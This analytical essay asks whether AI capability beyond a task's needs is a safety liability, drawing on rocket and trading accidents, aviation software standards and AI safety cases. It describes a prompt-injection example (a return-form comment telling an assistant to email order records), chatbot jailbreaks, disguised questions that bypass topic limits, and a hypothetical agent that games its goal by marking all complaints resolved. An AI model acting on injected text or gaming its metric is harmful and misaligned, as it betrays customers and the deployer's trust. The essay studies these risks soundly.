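# Is Capability Beyond What the Task Requires a Safety Liability in AI Systems?

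## What surplus capability is and why it might matter

Surplus capability is anything a system can do that its specified task does not require. Most AI products have a lot of it, because a company that wants software for one narrow job seldom trains a model for that job. Instead, it rents a general model and adds instructions. The common view that the extra ability is harmless as long as the product works may be right, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

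Suppose a retailer puts a support assistant on its website to answer questions about orders, such as where a parcel is, how to return a pair of shoes, or when a refund will arrive. The assistant runs on a general language model that can also write code, discuss microbiology and operate software, though nobody at the retailer wanted those abilities.

Real products look much like this. Amazon says its shopping assistant, named Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom-built model. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports that in March 2026 a user got the assistant to supply a correct formula for turning touch-sensor readings into digital data for a robot. The site's reporter got it to compare two processor designs on the first try, then failed with almost everything else.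 One reader commented that comparing two kinds of processor is exactly what a shopping assistant is for, which is a fair point, because it is often unclear what a task includes.

Chipotle's ordering bot strayed further from its job. Developers found that it would write Python code, and two of them wired it into a free coding tool before the company changed the product, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) rates the incident a minor embarrassment with a risk of large computing bills. The same article lists other misbehaving bots, but not all of them involve surplus capability. When the assistant at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket, began talking about its "mother", the likely cause was a script that people had written to make it more personable.

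### Specification, capability, disposition and permission

A specification is a written account of what a system must do, under which conditions, and what it must not do. The retailer's specification might require the assistant to answer order questions from logged-in customers and forbid it from revealing anyone else's address. Much of this usually goes into a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation.

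Capability is what the system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition: a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". So an assistant that has never written code for a customer can still have the capability to write it.

Disposition is what the system tends to do, which researchers often call its "propensity." *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes this from what a system can do. The retailer's system prompt changes the assistant's disposition by making it more likely to decline a question about bacteria, but it doesn't change what the assistant knows about them.

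*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. The study used system prompts to turn each of 20 openly downloadable models into 21 single-purpose agents, then asked those agents factual exam questions from unrelated fields. Another model also reworded each question to look like part of the agent's job while asking for the same information. In English, agents running on the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. For Llama-3.3, the figures were 69.7% and 4.2%. Both models accepted about 99% of on-topic questions.

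The experiment by Lei and colleagues shows that giving a model a written purpose restricts what it is allowed to do but leaves its capabilities unchanged. They go too far in concluding that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control in a fundamental way. Developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests, so a shop assistant that answers a history question has not shown that it would help with a poison. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their instructions better.

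Permission is a tool, credential or channel through which a system can act on the world. The support assistant can write a valid refund command, but money moves only if the retailer has connected the assistant to the payment system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of read-only access to a database, which prevents the system from modifying the data directly but leaves the model unchanged. Two retailers could therefore run the same model with the same instructions and face quite different risks if they grant it different permissions.

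Regulators have begun to make these distinctions too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (a term close in meaning to permissions) as well as its capabilities.

### Margin and unneeded functions

Surplus capability comes in two kinds. Margin is how much better the system does the required task than the specification demands. An unneeded function is an ability to do something the task never calls for. If the retailer requires the assistant to settle 90% of order questions and it settles 98%, the margin is eight percentage points. The assistant's skill in microbiology is an unneeded function because settling order questions never calls for it.

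Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized exams, gives margin a fairly exact form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out the usual equation for the chance that a system succeeds at a test question:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a = 1 and the questions about orders are equally difficult, the assistant needs θ to exceed b by about 2.2 to succeed nine times in ten. If θ exceeds b by 4, the assistant succeeds about 98% of the time, and the extra 1.8 is margin. More margin raises the success rate further, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

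That calculation doesn't involve microbiology. An unneeded function would be measured on a different scale, for which the retailer has written no questions and set no pass mark. Distinguishing the margin from unneeded functions matters in practice because a retailer that tests its assistant on order questions will also measure the margin, but could run those tests for years without learning anything about the unneeded functions.

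The line between required and surplus capability depends on how the retailer describes the task. If a customer writes in Portuguese or pastes in an error message from the checkout page, answering an order question requires translation or reading code. The more loosely the retailer words the specification, the more of the model's abilities count as required, and "help customers" arguably covers nearly all of them. Calling an ability required or surplus also doesn't settle whether it is good or bad to have. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same additional capability might help catch errors in one deployment and assist harmful use in another.

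### Where the surplus comes from and how it reaches the world

A general language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It picks up some programming and biology because they help it predict the next line of a program or the next sentence of a biology paper. Later training shapes how the model behaves, but it already has a broad range of abilities by then. Developers don't choose these abilities one by one, so they find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards and, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, may not foresee every use.

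By itself, a model only produces output. An AI agent is a model placed inside software that carries out each step the model proposes and returns the result, so the model can propose the next one. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for AI applications, describes how developers give models tools in this way and may also let the model choose which tool to call. As an agent, the retailer's assistant could look up an order, find that the parcel is lost, fill in a refund form and email the customer. Surplus capability that would affect only a chatbot's words can therefore affect an agent's actions, within whatever permissions the retailer has granted.

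Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places hostile instructions in content that an AI system reads while working. For example, someone could write in the comment box of a return form that the assistant should ignore its other tasks and email the last hundred order records to a certain address. The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the comment as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text has authority. Security lists often use the term more broadly, to include instructions that a user types in directly. Prompt injection ranked first again in the August 2026 edition of the OWASP list, though SC Media notes that reported incidents remain few.

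### Three versions of the claim that surplus is harmless

The modest version, the idle claim, is that unneeded functions stay idle unless something calls them. On this view, the retailer's assistant's knowledge of microbiology is like the cosine key on a pocket calculator, which does nothing until someone presses it. This is a reasonable picture of much conventional software, because a function often sits in its own stretch of code and engineers can trace what triggers it. It fits language models less well. They have no separate microbiology module to inspect, and anyone with access to the chat window can call on that knowledge by typing a sentence. The idle claim could still be true of such a system, but it would be much less reassuring because so many people could activate the unneeded functions.

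The specification claim, which is bolder, is that a system that meets its specification is safe, whatever else it can do. Nancy Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* gives three ways in which software can be reliable and "correct" but still unsafe. The requirements may call for behaviour that is dangerous in the wider system, or they may omit behaviour that safety needs. The third, which involves surplus capability, is that the software may do something unintended and unsafe beyond what the requirements cover.

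In her Communications of the ACM column, she blames bad requirements, writing that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from the faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This gives some support to the specification claim, because the retailer could complete its requirements by adding to the list of things the assistant must not do until meeting the list amounts to being safe. The claim is then true almost by definition, and all the difficulty is in writing the list. The list may be short for a machine with one function, but nobody knows how to write it in full for a model that can discuss any subject and operate most software, or how to check that the model complies with every line.

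The last claim, more-is-better, is that more ability is always at least as good as less. It rests on the reasonable intuition that extra options cannot make someone worse off, since that person can ignore them and do what they would have done anyway. Likewise, in the equation for test success, raising θ never lowers the chance of success.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show that the ordinary capability curve assumes extra capability never hurts. They wanted to measure dispositions, where too much can be as bad as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too cautious or too reckless picks wrongly. Their equation multiplies two curves, one rising past a lower limit and the other falling past an upper limit, so success is likely only between the two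 limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out and the ordinary capability equation remains.

This does not prove the more-is-better claim, because the framework defines a capability as something that only ever helps with the task, and it measures only success at the task. The claim therefore looks strong for margin, where extra capability just means better answers to order questions, but it has little support for unneeded functions, whose effects the score would not capture. The argument from extra options also has a gap for unneeded functions, because it assumes that whoever benefits from the options also chooses among them. A customer, an attacker or the model itself may be choosing on the retailer's behalf.

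### The opposing claim and the routes to harm

The opposing claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that surplus capability needs its own safety argument. The retailer must show that the assistant answers order questions well, and must also give some reason to think that the rest of what the model can do will cause no unacceptable harm. Safety engineers call this absence of unacceptable harm "innocuity". The strong form is that surplus capability should be removed by default, and anyone who wants to keep an ability must justify keeping it. Computer security has long applied a similar rule to access, called least privilege.

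Someone can accept the weak form without removing any capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the safety arguments available to them. Some rest on controls around the system, such as allowing it to run only approved tools in an isolated environment. Others rest on the system itself being unable to do the dangerous thing or refusing to do it. This second group includes claims about both capability and disposition, and the off-topic experiments give some idea of how far apart those can be.

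The strong form of the claim is hard to believe for margin, since few people would want the retailer to make its assistant worse at order questions until it only just passed. It is more plausible for unneeded functions, though that depends on the drawbacks of removing them and whether removal works.

There are four main routes by which surplus could do harm:

- **Accidental activation.** An ordinary message sets off an ability that nobody meant to use. A customer asks whether a cleaning product is safe to mix with another, and the assistant improvises chemistry advice.
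- **Attack.** An outsider turns the assistant against the retailer or its customers, for example through an instruction hidden in a return form.
- **Misuse.** A user gets the assistant to do something harmful to third parties, such as writing malicious code, while the retailer pays for the computing.
- **The system's own choice of means.** An agent with a legitimate goal reaches it by a method its owner would have forbidden. An assistant under instructions to clear the backlog of complaints might discover that it can mark them all as resolved.

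The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses broader categories: misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment across society. Accidental activation and the system's own choice of means would both count as malfunctions there, but they call for different remedies. A filter on incoming questions might stop the chemistry advice, but it would not help with the complaints, where every question was on topic and the agent was performing very well by one measure. Margin can also matter when the system chooses its own means, since an agent that is better at clearing backlogs may also be better at finding ways to do so that nobody thought to rule out.

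## Unneeded functions in safety-critical engineering

Engineers know accidental activation better than any other route to harm, because it requires only old software, not an attacker or an intelligent machine. It contributed to two well-documented accidents. In each, an unneeded function started the trouble, but several other things had to go wrong before it became a disaster.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, veered off course about half a minute later and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software inherited from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

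The rocket relied on two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and motion. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. Before launch, an alignment routine in each unit worked out which way was down and which way was north. The routine assumed that the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after liftoff.

Alignment kept running after lift-off because of a feature carried over from Ariane 4. If a countdown on that rocket stopped in the last few seconds, realigning the units from scratch would take 45 minutes or more, and the launch team could miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the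 feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. On Ariane 5, alignment ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

Less than three seconds passed between the first error and the break-up:

1. The alignment routine was still computing a value known as horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal speed that the unit senses. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
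2. The routine tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this sort. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
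4. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

The board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off. It added the general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed." This is the only one of the 14 recommendations in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* that deals with unneeded functions. The others are mostly about testing, reviews and error handling.

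That proportion seems about right, given how much else went wrong. The engineers had already looked for conversions that might overflow. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, leaving out horizontal bias and two others. They did this partly to keep the processor's workload under 80% and partly because they thought these values could never get too large. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Besides carrying code it did not need, the rocket lacked overflow protection that its engineers had wrongly judged unnecessary.

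The automatic shutdown was also a mistake. The Ariane programme had planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a spare makes sense. A spare running the same software does not protect against a software error, and two units with working hardware shut down almost simultaneously. Testing could also have caught the problem, but nobody ran the unit through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, and software models replaced the two units in simulations of the whole rocket.

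The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) match this wider diagnosis. The programme committed to switching off alignment after lift-off, but also to stopping the processor from shutting down when it detects a fault, and to testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories.

The unneeded alignment routine was therefore only one cause of the rocket's loss. If the engineers had protected the conversion, or let the processor continue with its best estimates, the rocket would probably have survived with the routine still running. But the routine added risk without any benefit to Ariane 5, whereas a needed calculation that might overflow at least has a benefit to weigh against the danger.

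### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its bad morning came on 1 August 2012, but the account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) starts nine years earlier. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.)

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different place in the program. After this change, Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete, but nobody noticed because nobody retested the unused feature.

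In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, those seven handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without stopping.

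The router was processing 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders into the market, according to the SEC's (2013) announcement of its $12 million settlement with Knight. The SEC's formal order describes the 4 million as completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

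Knight lacked several ordinary precautions that could have prevented or limited this. It did not require a second technician to check the deployment. The router did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account where the unexplained positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but breaching it did not stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians responded by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

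The SEC brought its case against Knight under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. It faulted Knight for having no controls to prevent old code on a server from being activated, but leaving the code there was not itself an offence. A firm-wide limit that blocked further orders would have capped the loss, even if the bug had been in code that Knight needed.

### Why nobody caught them

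The claim that unneeded functions stay idle unless something calls them was false of the alignment routine, which ran on every flight. Power Peg did stay idle for nine years, but the rest of the program changed in that time, so when the function was called in 2012, it no longer behaved as it had when Knight tested and used it.

Neither function had been tested in the conditions where it eventually ran, which is a common problem. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* explains that teams often reuse software from earlier projects, including functions that the new mission does not require. A mission's test programme only has to verify what the mission requires, so the extra functions typically go untested, and a team that keeps closely to its specification may learn less about them.

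Engineers can have good reason to leave such code alone. Lions presumes that the Ariane engineers kept the alignment routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well, and Knight's 2005 change shows how an edit in one place can break something in another. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* advises teams to remove unused code where possible, but only after making sure that no other process depends on it. Two famous accidents also provide little evidence of how often unneeded functions do harm. The same alignment routine flew on Ariane 4 without ever causing this failure, and much software carries old code for years without incident.

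### How aviation rules treat unneeded code

Aviation authorities judge aircraft software using DO-178C, guidance that industry bodies published in December 2011. Europe's equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be, from level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety.

Much of the guidance depends on tracing. Developers must link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then follow the links from requirement to code to see whether anything is missing, and from code back to requirement to find anything that nobody asked for.

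Developers can still add behavior that no higher-level requirement mentions, such as retrying a failed sensor reading three times. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that, under the revised guidance, developers must give a reason for each derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those people may notice a hazard that the programmer missed, because they know what the sensor is connected to.

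Tests provide a further check. Developers write them from the requirements, never from the code, and then measure which code the tests exercised. If the tests cover every requirement and some code still has not run, someone has to explain why. NASA's software handbook lists four possible explanations: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is extraneous or dead, or the code is deactivated. DO-178C gives "extraneous", "dead" and "deactivated" particular meanings.

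| Type of code | What it is | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous | Code that is present by mistake and traces to no requirement, whether or not it can run | Remove it, or show that it is absent from the finished program and that procedures will keep it out of later versions |
| Dead | Extraneous code that is in the finished program but cannot run | Remove it |
| Deactivated | Code that is present on purpose and traces to a requirement, but is not meant to run in this configuration | Declare it in the plans, build a mechanism that stops it from running by accident, and develop it as carefully as the rest |

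DO-178C introduced the category of extraneous code. The older guidance had a term for mistaken code that could not run, but mistaken code that can run is more worrying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's engineers to check that companies classify their unneeded code properly. The classification matters because deactivated code may stay on the aircraft. Developers may even be able to verify it less thoroughly if they do not intend it to run in any configuration.

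The amount of work also depends on how serious a failure would be. For level D software, where a failure would be minor, developers no longer have to submit source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use commercial products. For level A, they must check whether the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, added instructions that don't come from that code, and verify any such instructions separately.

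DO-178C does not cover rockets or stock trading, but applying it to the two accidents is instructive. Power Peg could still run, so it was not dead code. It had no current requirement, so it would have counted as extraneous, and Knight would have had to delete it. To keep it, Knight would have needed a written requirement, proper tests and a mechanism to stop it from starting by accident. Instead, Knight reused Power Peg's "on" switch for something else, which made an accidental start more likely.

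The alignment routine is a harder case. It traced to a requirement, though one that made sense only for Ariane 4, and it ran in normal operation, so a measurement of untested code would not have singled it out. Tracing is much better at finding code without a requirement than at finding a requirement that has lost its purpose. Finding the latter requires someone to ask whether the specification is still right.

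### Cars and medical devices

A car can hurt someone even when every part of it works as designed. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van for a real one and brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards of this kind, while the older ISO 26262 deals with faults. Engineers usually call ISO 21448 SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

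Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make known hazardous situations safe by improving the function or restricting where it operates, and they search for unknown ones through testing. They must then argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway treat ISO 21448 as the car industry's counterpart to rules about harmful extra functions, because it covers unintended behaviour in a system that is operating correctly. The comparison is a bit loose. Most of these hazards arise because a required function is not good enough, and the remedy for the braking system is better perception, which is a form of margin. The standard is more relevant to the claim that a system is safe if it meets its specification. Under ISO 21448, a car maker can't rely on that claim,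 because the specification may omit situations such as encountering a van with a picture on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with unneeded functions more directly, because medical software often does several jobs. A phone app might analyse heart rhythms, which is a medical device function, and also keep an exercise diary. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA does not regulate the diary as a device, but it may assess how the diary affects the heart-rhythm function. In its 2020 guidance on products with multiple functions, the FDA tells manufacturers to determine whether the other function affects the one under review and, if so, whether that effect could increase risk or worsen performance. For example, the diary might use so much memory that the rhythm analysis stalls. A manufacturer that keeps the two functions well separated can more easily show that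 this cannot happen.

### The Overarching Properties

The most general statement of what engineers want from unneeded functions comes from the Overarching Properties, which a small group developed for aircraft approval. They grew out of a December 2015 workshop where the FAA asked specialists from industry and government to see whether they could reduce the many objectives in existing rules to a handful. Holloway (2019) recalls in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm when the group presented the properties in Texas in 2016.

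The group then spent about two years trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed problems with those criteria, so in 2019 the group published the properties alone and turned to a method in which a company argues explicitly that its product has them. A guide to writing such arguments followed in 2022. Holloway's 2019 account is not official guidance, and he acknowledges that nobody had yet shown conclusively that the properties are enough to justify approving a product.

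There are three of them:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what its stakeholders need, including what safety and the law require.
- Correctness: the product does what the record says, under all the normal and abnormal conditions that people can foresee.
- Innocuity: no part of the product that the record does not call for has an unacceptable impact.

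An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which is the systematic study of how the product could fail, how serious each failure would be and how the design guards against it. To show innocuity, a company therefore needs a written record of the intended behaviour, so that it can tell which parts are extra, and a list of the failures that matter. It also needs a safety assessment that covers the whole product, including the extra parts, and it has to show that none of those parts undermines the assessment. For example, an unused menu page that takes up a little memory can stay if there is plenty of memory to spare. Showing innocuity is manageable when engineers can divide a product into parts and examine each one, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

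Holloway gives two reasons for not adopting the simpler rule of banning extra parts altogether. First, companies build products from existing components and may need only part of each one. Second, developers make decisions that add behaviour, in the form of derived requirements, and checking for innocuity gives them another chance to catch any that are dangerous.

The three properties help separate the causes of the two accidents. At Knight, the missing update on the eighth server was a failure of correctness, and the broken Power Peg code was a failure of innocuity. On Ariane 5, the decisions to leave out the new trajectory and to shut down after any error were failures of intent, because the supplier built to the specification. The alignment routine failed on either innocuity or intent, depending on whether the old Ariane 4 requirement counts as part of the record.

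Ariane 5 also shows how an argument for innocuity can go wrong. Its engineers had considered the unprotected variables and concluded that they were harmless, as such an argument requires, but they did so without data from Ariane 5 itself. The inquiry board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. The same presumption makes sense for unneeded functions, because plausible explanations of why they are harmless are easy to produce and seldom tested.

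None of this is an argument against safety margin. Correctness sets a minimum for the required function but no maximum, and Holloway takes it to include robustness, meaning that the product still works in abnormal conditions. A product that barely meets its requirements in normal conditions is unlikely to be robust. Ariane 4 avoided the overflow because its horizontal bias stayed well below the limit. A 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 2.1 billion, would almost certainly have given Ariane 5 the same protection.

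Safety engineering therefore only partly supports the strong claim that surplus capability should be removed by default. DO-178C comes close to requiring removal for code included by mistake, and computer security has a similar rule for unneeded features, called least functionality. Otherwise, these rules permit an unneeded function if its owner can provide evidence that it is harmless, and they favor required functions that perform better than specified.

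## Showing that unneeded behaviour in a neural network is harmless

An engineer who wants to show that an unneeded function in conventional software is harmless can start by finding it. Power Peg, for example, was a particular stretch of code that Knight could have tested, locked or deleted. Nobody can pick out an unneeded function in a neural network this way, so engineers who want to put a network in an aircraft need a different kind of argument.

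### Why tracing fails

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers until it produces an output. Developers choose the number of layers, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers.

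The tracing that DO-178C requires reveals little about such a network. The code that multiplies the weights is short and easy to link to a requirement, but it would look much the same whether the network recognised runways or tumours. The behaviour comes from the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. For example, a network that must find the centre of a runway by day and by night has no set of weights labelled for night, and an engineer who adjusted some weights to improve its performance at night would probably change its daytime answers too. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) conclude in *ML meets aerospace* that existing aviation standards don't directly apply to such systems, partly because data specify the behaviour and partly because inspecting a network's internals reveals so little.

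Measuring which code the tests exercised doesn't help much either. In a simple network, almost every line of the program runs on every input, so a single test image gives nearly full coverage. Unintended behaviour comes from the same weights as the intended behaviour, on inputs that nobody tried. Engineers can't find it by looking for untested code, and they can't remove it without risking the behaviour they want.

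Some tracing is still possible, for example from a requirement to the training data and tests that address it. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list traceability as evidence, but only where it applies. They also ask for evidence that the component does its job correctly and that it does not contribute to failures of the whole aircraft. The requirement about failures is close to innocuity, but meeting it does not require identifying the unneeded part. They leave open how much evidence would be enough.

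### The runway-alignment network

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through an argument of this kind in detail in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They, most of them at GE Aerospace, wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. Their example is a hypothetical system for keeping an aircraft aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown, which might be useful if the pilot were incapacitated. They assign it to level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

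Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects images too unlike the training data and a network that turns the remaining images into two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system calculates a correction from the three pairs of numbers and sends it to the autopilot.

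The network is tiny. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway from one type of aircraft. Software first shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. If the network's first layer only holds those 128 pixels, the network has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have many billions.

Even a network this small doesn't divide neatly into parts with separate functions. The developers trained one version on night images alone, and its error score at night was 21.6, compared with 15.7 for the version trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images. Training on daytime images apparently helped at night, which suggests that the two skills share weights.

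Paul and colleagues therefore don't try to sort the network into needed and unneeded parts. Their argument for innocuity has two premises:

1. A safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the network and its filter, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact on the larger system.
2. A requirement mitigates each failure condition. The requirement can apply to the network and its filter, or to a component downstream that receives their output.

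The conclusion follows by contradiction. If some part of the network could cause an unacceptable impact, it could do so only through a failure condition. The assessment has identified every failure condition and the requirements have addressed them, so no such part exists.

A failure condition is not always a fault. A network will sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that was not in its training data. Paul and colleagues regard this as acceptable behaviour, since no network is right every time, but they still count it as a failure condition because a wrong answer could steer the aircraft off the runway.

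They show how requirements might deal with two of these conditions. The first is that the network might make mistakes when an image is slightly noisy or tilted. To address this, they require the training data to cover every known variation that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The second is that the network might give a wrong answer on an ordinary but unfamiliar image, which no requirement on the network can rule out. The design has three perception units because a single unit has nothing to check its answer against and so can't catch the mistake. If all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce that it can't determine the aircraft's position.

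This rule would miss any error that all three units made, because they would agree with one another and the system would announce nothing. Paul and colleagues analyse only one network, and three copies of it could all misread the same unusual runway marking, much as Ariane 5's two identical reference units failed almost simultaneously. The different camera angles might help, but using different networks would be safer. Luettig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a case study of a system that identifies aircraft lights by their electrical behaviour. Emergency lighting must not fail from a single common cause, so they call for backup parts that are dissimilar as well as redundant.

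An announcement also helps only if a person or another system can act on it, and one version of the runway system has no human supervisor. But Paul and colleagues offer the three units as a simple illustration, so these gaps weaken the example more than the method.

The method's weak point is its first premise. The argument by contradiction needs a complete list of failure conditions, but Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found every failure condition of a non-deterministic system in the real world. They also say that their own published list is not exhaustive.

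The premise is still fairly believable for this network, because the network can affect the aircraft only through two numbers. Whatever happens among the weights, the network can fail only by giving a wrong number or omitting one. A downstream check for wrong numbers only has to detect the error, whether it was caused by glare, rain, a dirty lens or something else.

### Putting a general model in its place

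Paul and colleagues confine their argument to networks that learn from labelled examples, though they think it could be adapted to others. Suppose the aircraft maker replaced this network with a general model that could also read, write and discuss microbiology. How much of the argument would still apply depends on what the general model is allowed to output.

If the general model could still send only two numbers to the flight management system, much of the argument would hold, because the model's knowledge of microbiology could not affect the wheels. The numbers could be wrong for new reasons, since a model that can read might respond to words painted on a truck beside the runway, but the downstream check would work as before. The larger problem would be with the requirements on the model itself. A filter that rejects images unlike the training data is of little use when those data include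 almost every kind of image. And a company that rents a model can't dictate what went into its training.

The retailer's support assistant is a much harder case, because it can output any text and take any action that its tools allow. The first premise requires a list of every harmful thing it might write or do, which is no easier to complete than the retailer's list of prohibitions. The second premise is also harder to support. Software can easily compare three angles, but three emails can be worded differently and all be fine, or they can all give the same bad advice about cleaning products.

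The assessment would also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that some of a general model's behaviour emerges only in use, and that the supplier may update the model without notice. The retailer could then be running a model it had not assessed.

The size of the network therefore matters less than the range of things it can affect. Unneeded behaviour is easier to show harmless in a huge model that outputs only two numbers than in a small one with access to email.

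### Unable, prevented or not disposed

A developer who can't show that each part of a model is harmless can still argue that the model won't cause a particular harm. The three main arguments are that the model is unable to cause the harm, that something prevents it from doing so, and that it isn't disposed to.

The runway network can't write malicious code, which is so obvious that nobody would bother to put it in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). It also can't commit fraud, blackmail anyone, give bad medical advice or cause any number of other harms that its engineers never thought about. Arguing from inability takes very little work for a narrow system because it rules out all these harms at once, without anyone having to list them.

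The retailer's assistant can write code, so the retailer can't argue that it is unable to write malicious code. The retailer could argue instead that a filter blocks requests for malicious code, or that the model refuses them. Each argument needs its own evidence, because a filter might miss a disguised request and a refusal might depend on the wording, as it did for the off-topic questions that Lei and colleagues disguised. For each harmful ability that a model has beyond its task, the deployer must replace an argument about inability with one about prevention or disposition.

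This doesn't happen to every inability argument at once. A model might be able to write a malicious script but not to run a hacking campaign for months without being caught. Even a very general model may still be safe from causing the gravest harms because it isn't good enough to cause them. But that safety depends on how far the model falls short as well as on its unneeded functions, since a small improvement in planning or coding could make such a harm possible.

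It is also hard to prove that a model cannot do something. One success shows that it can, but a failure might mean only that the test was too short, the instructions were poor or the model held back.

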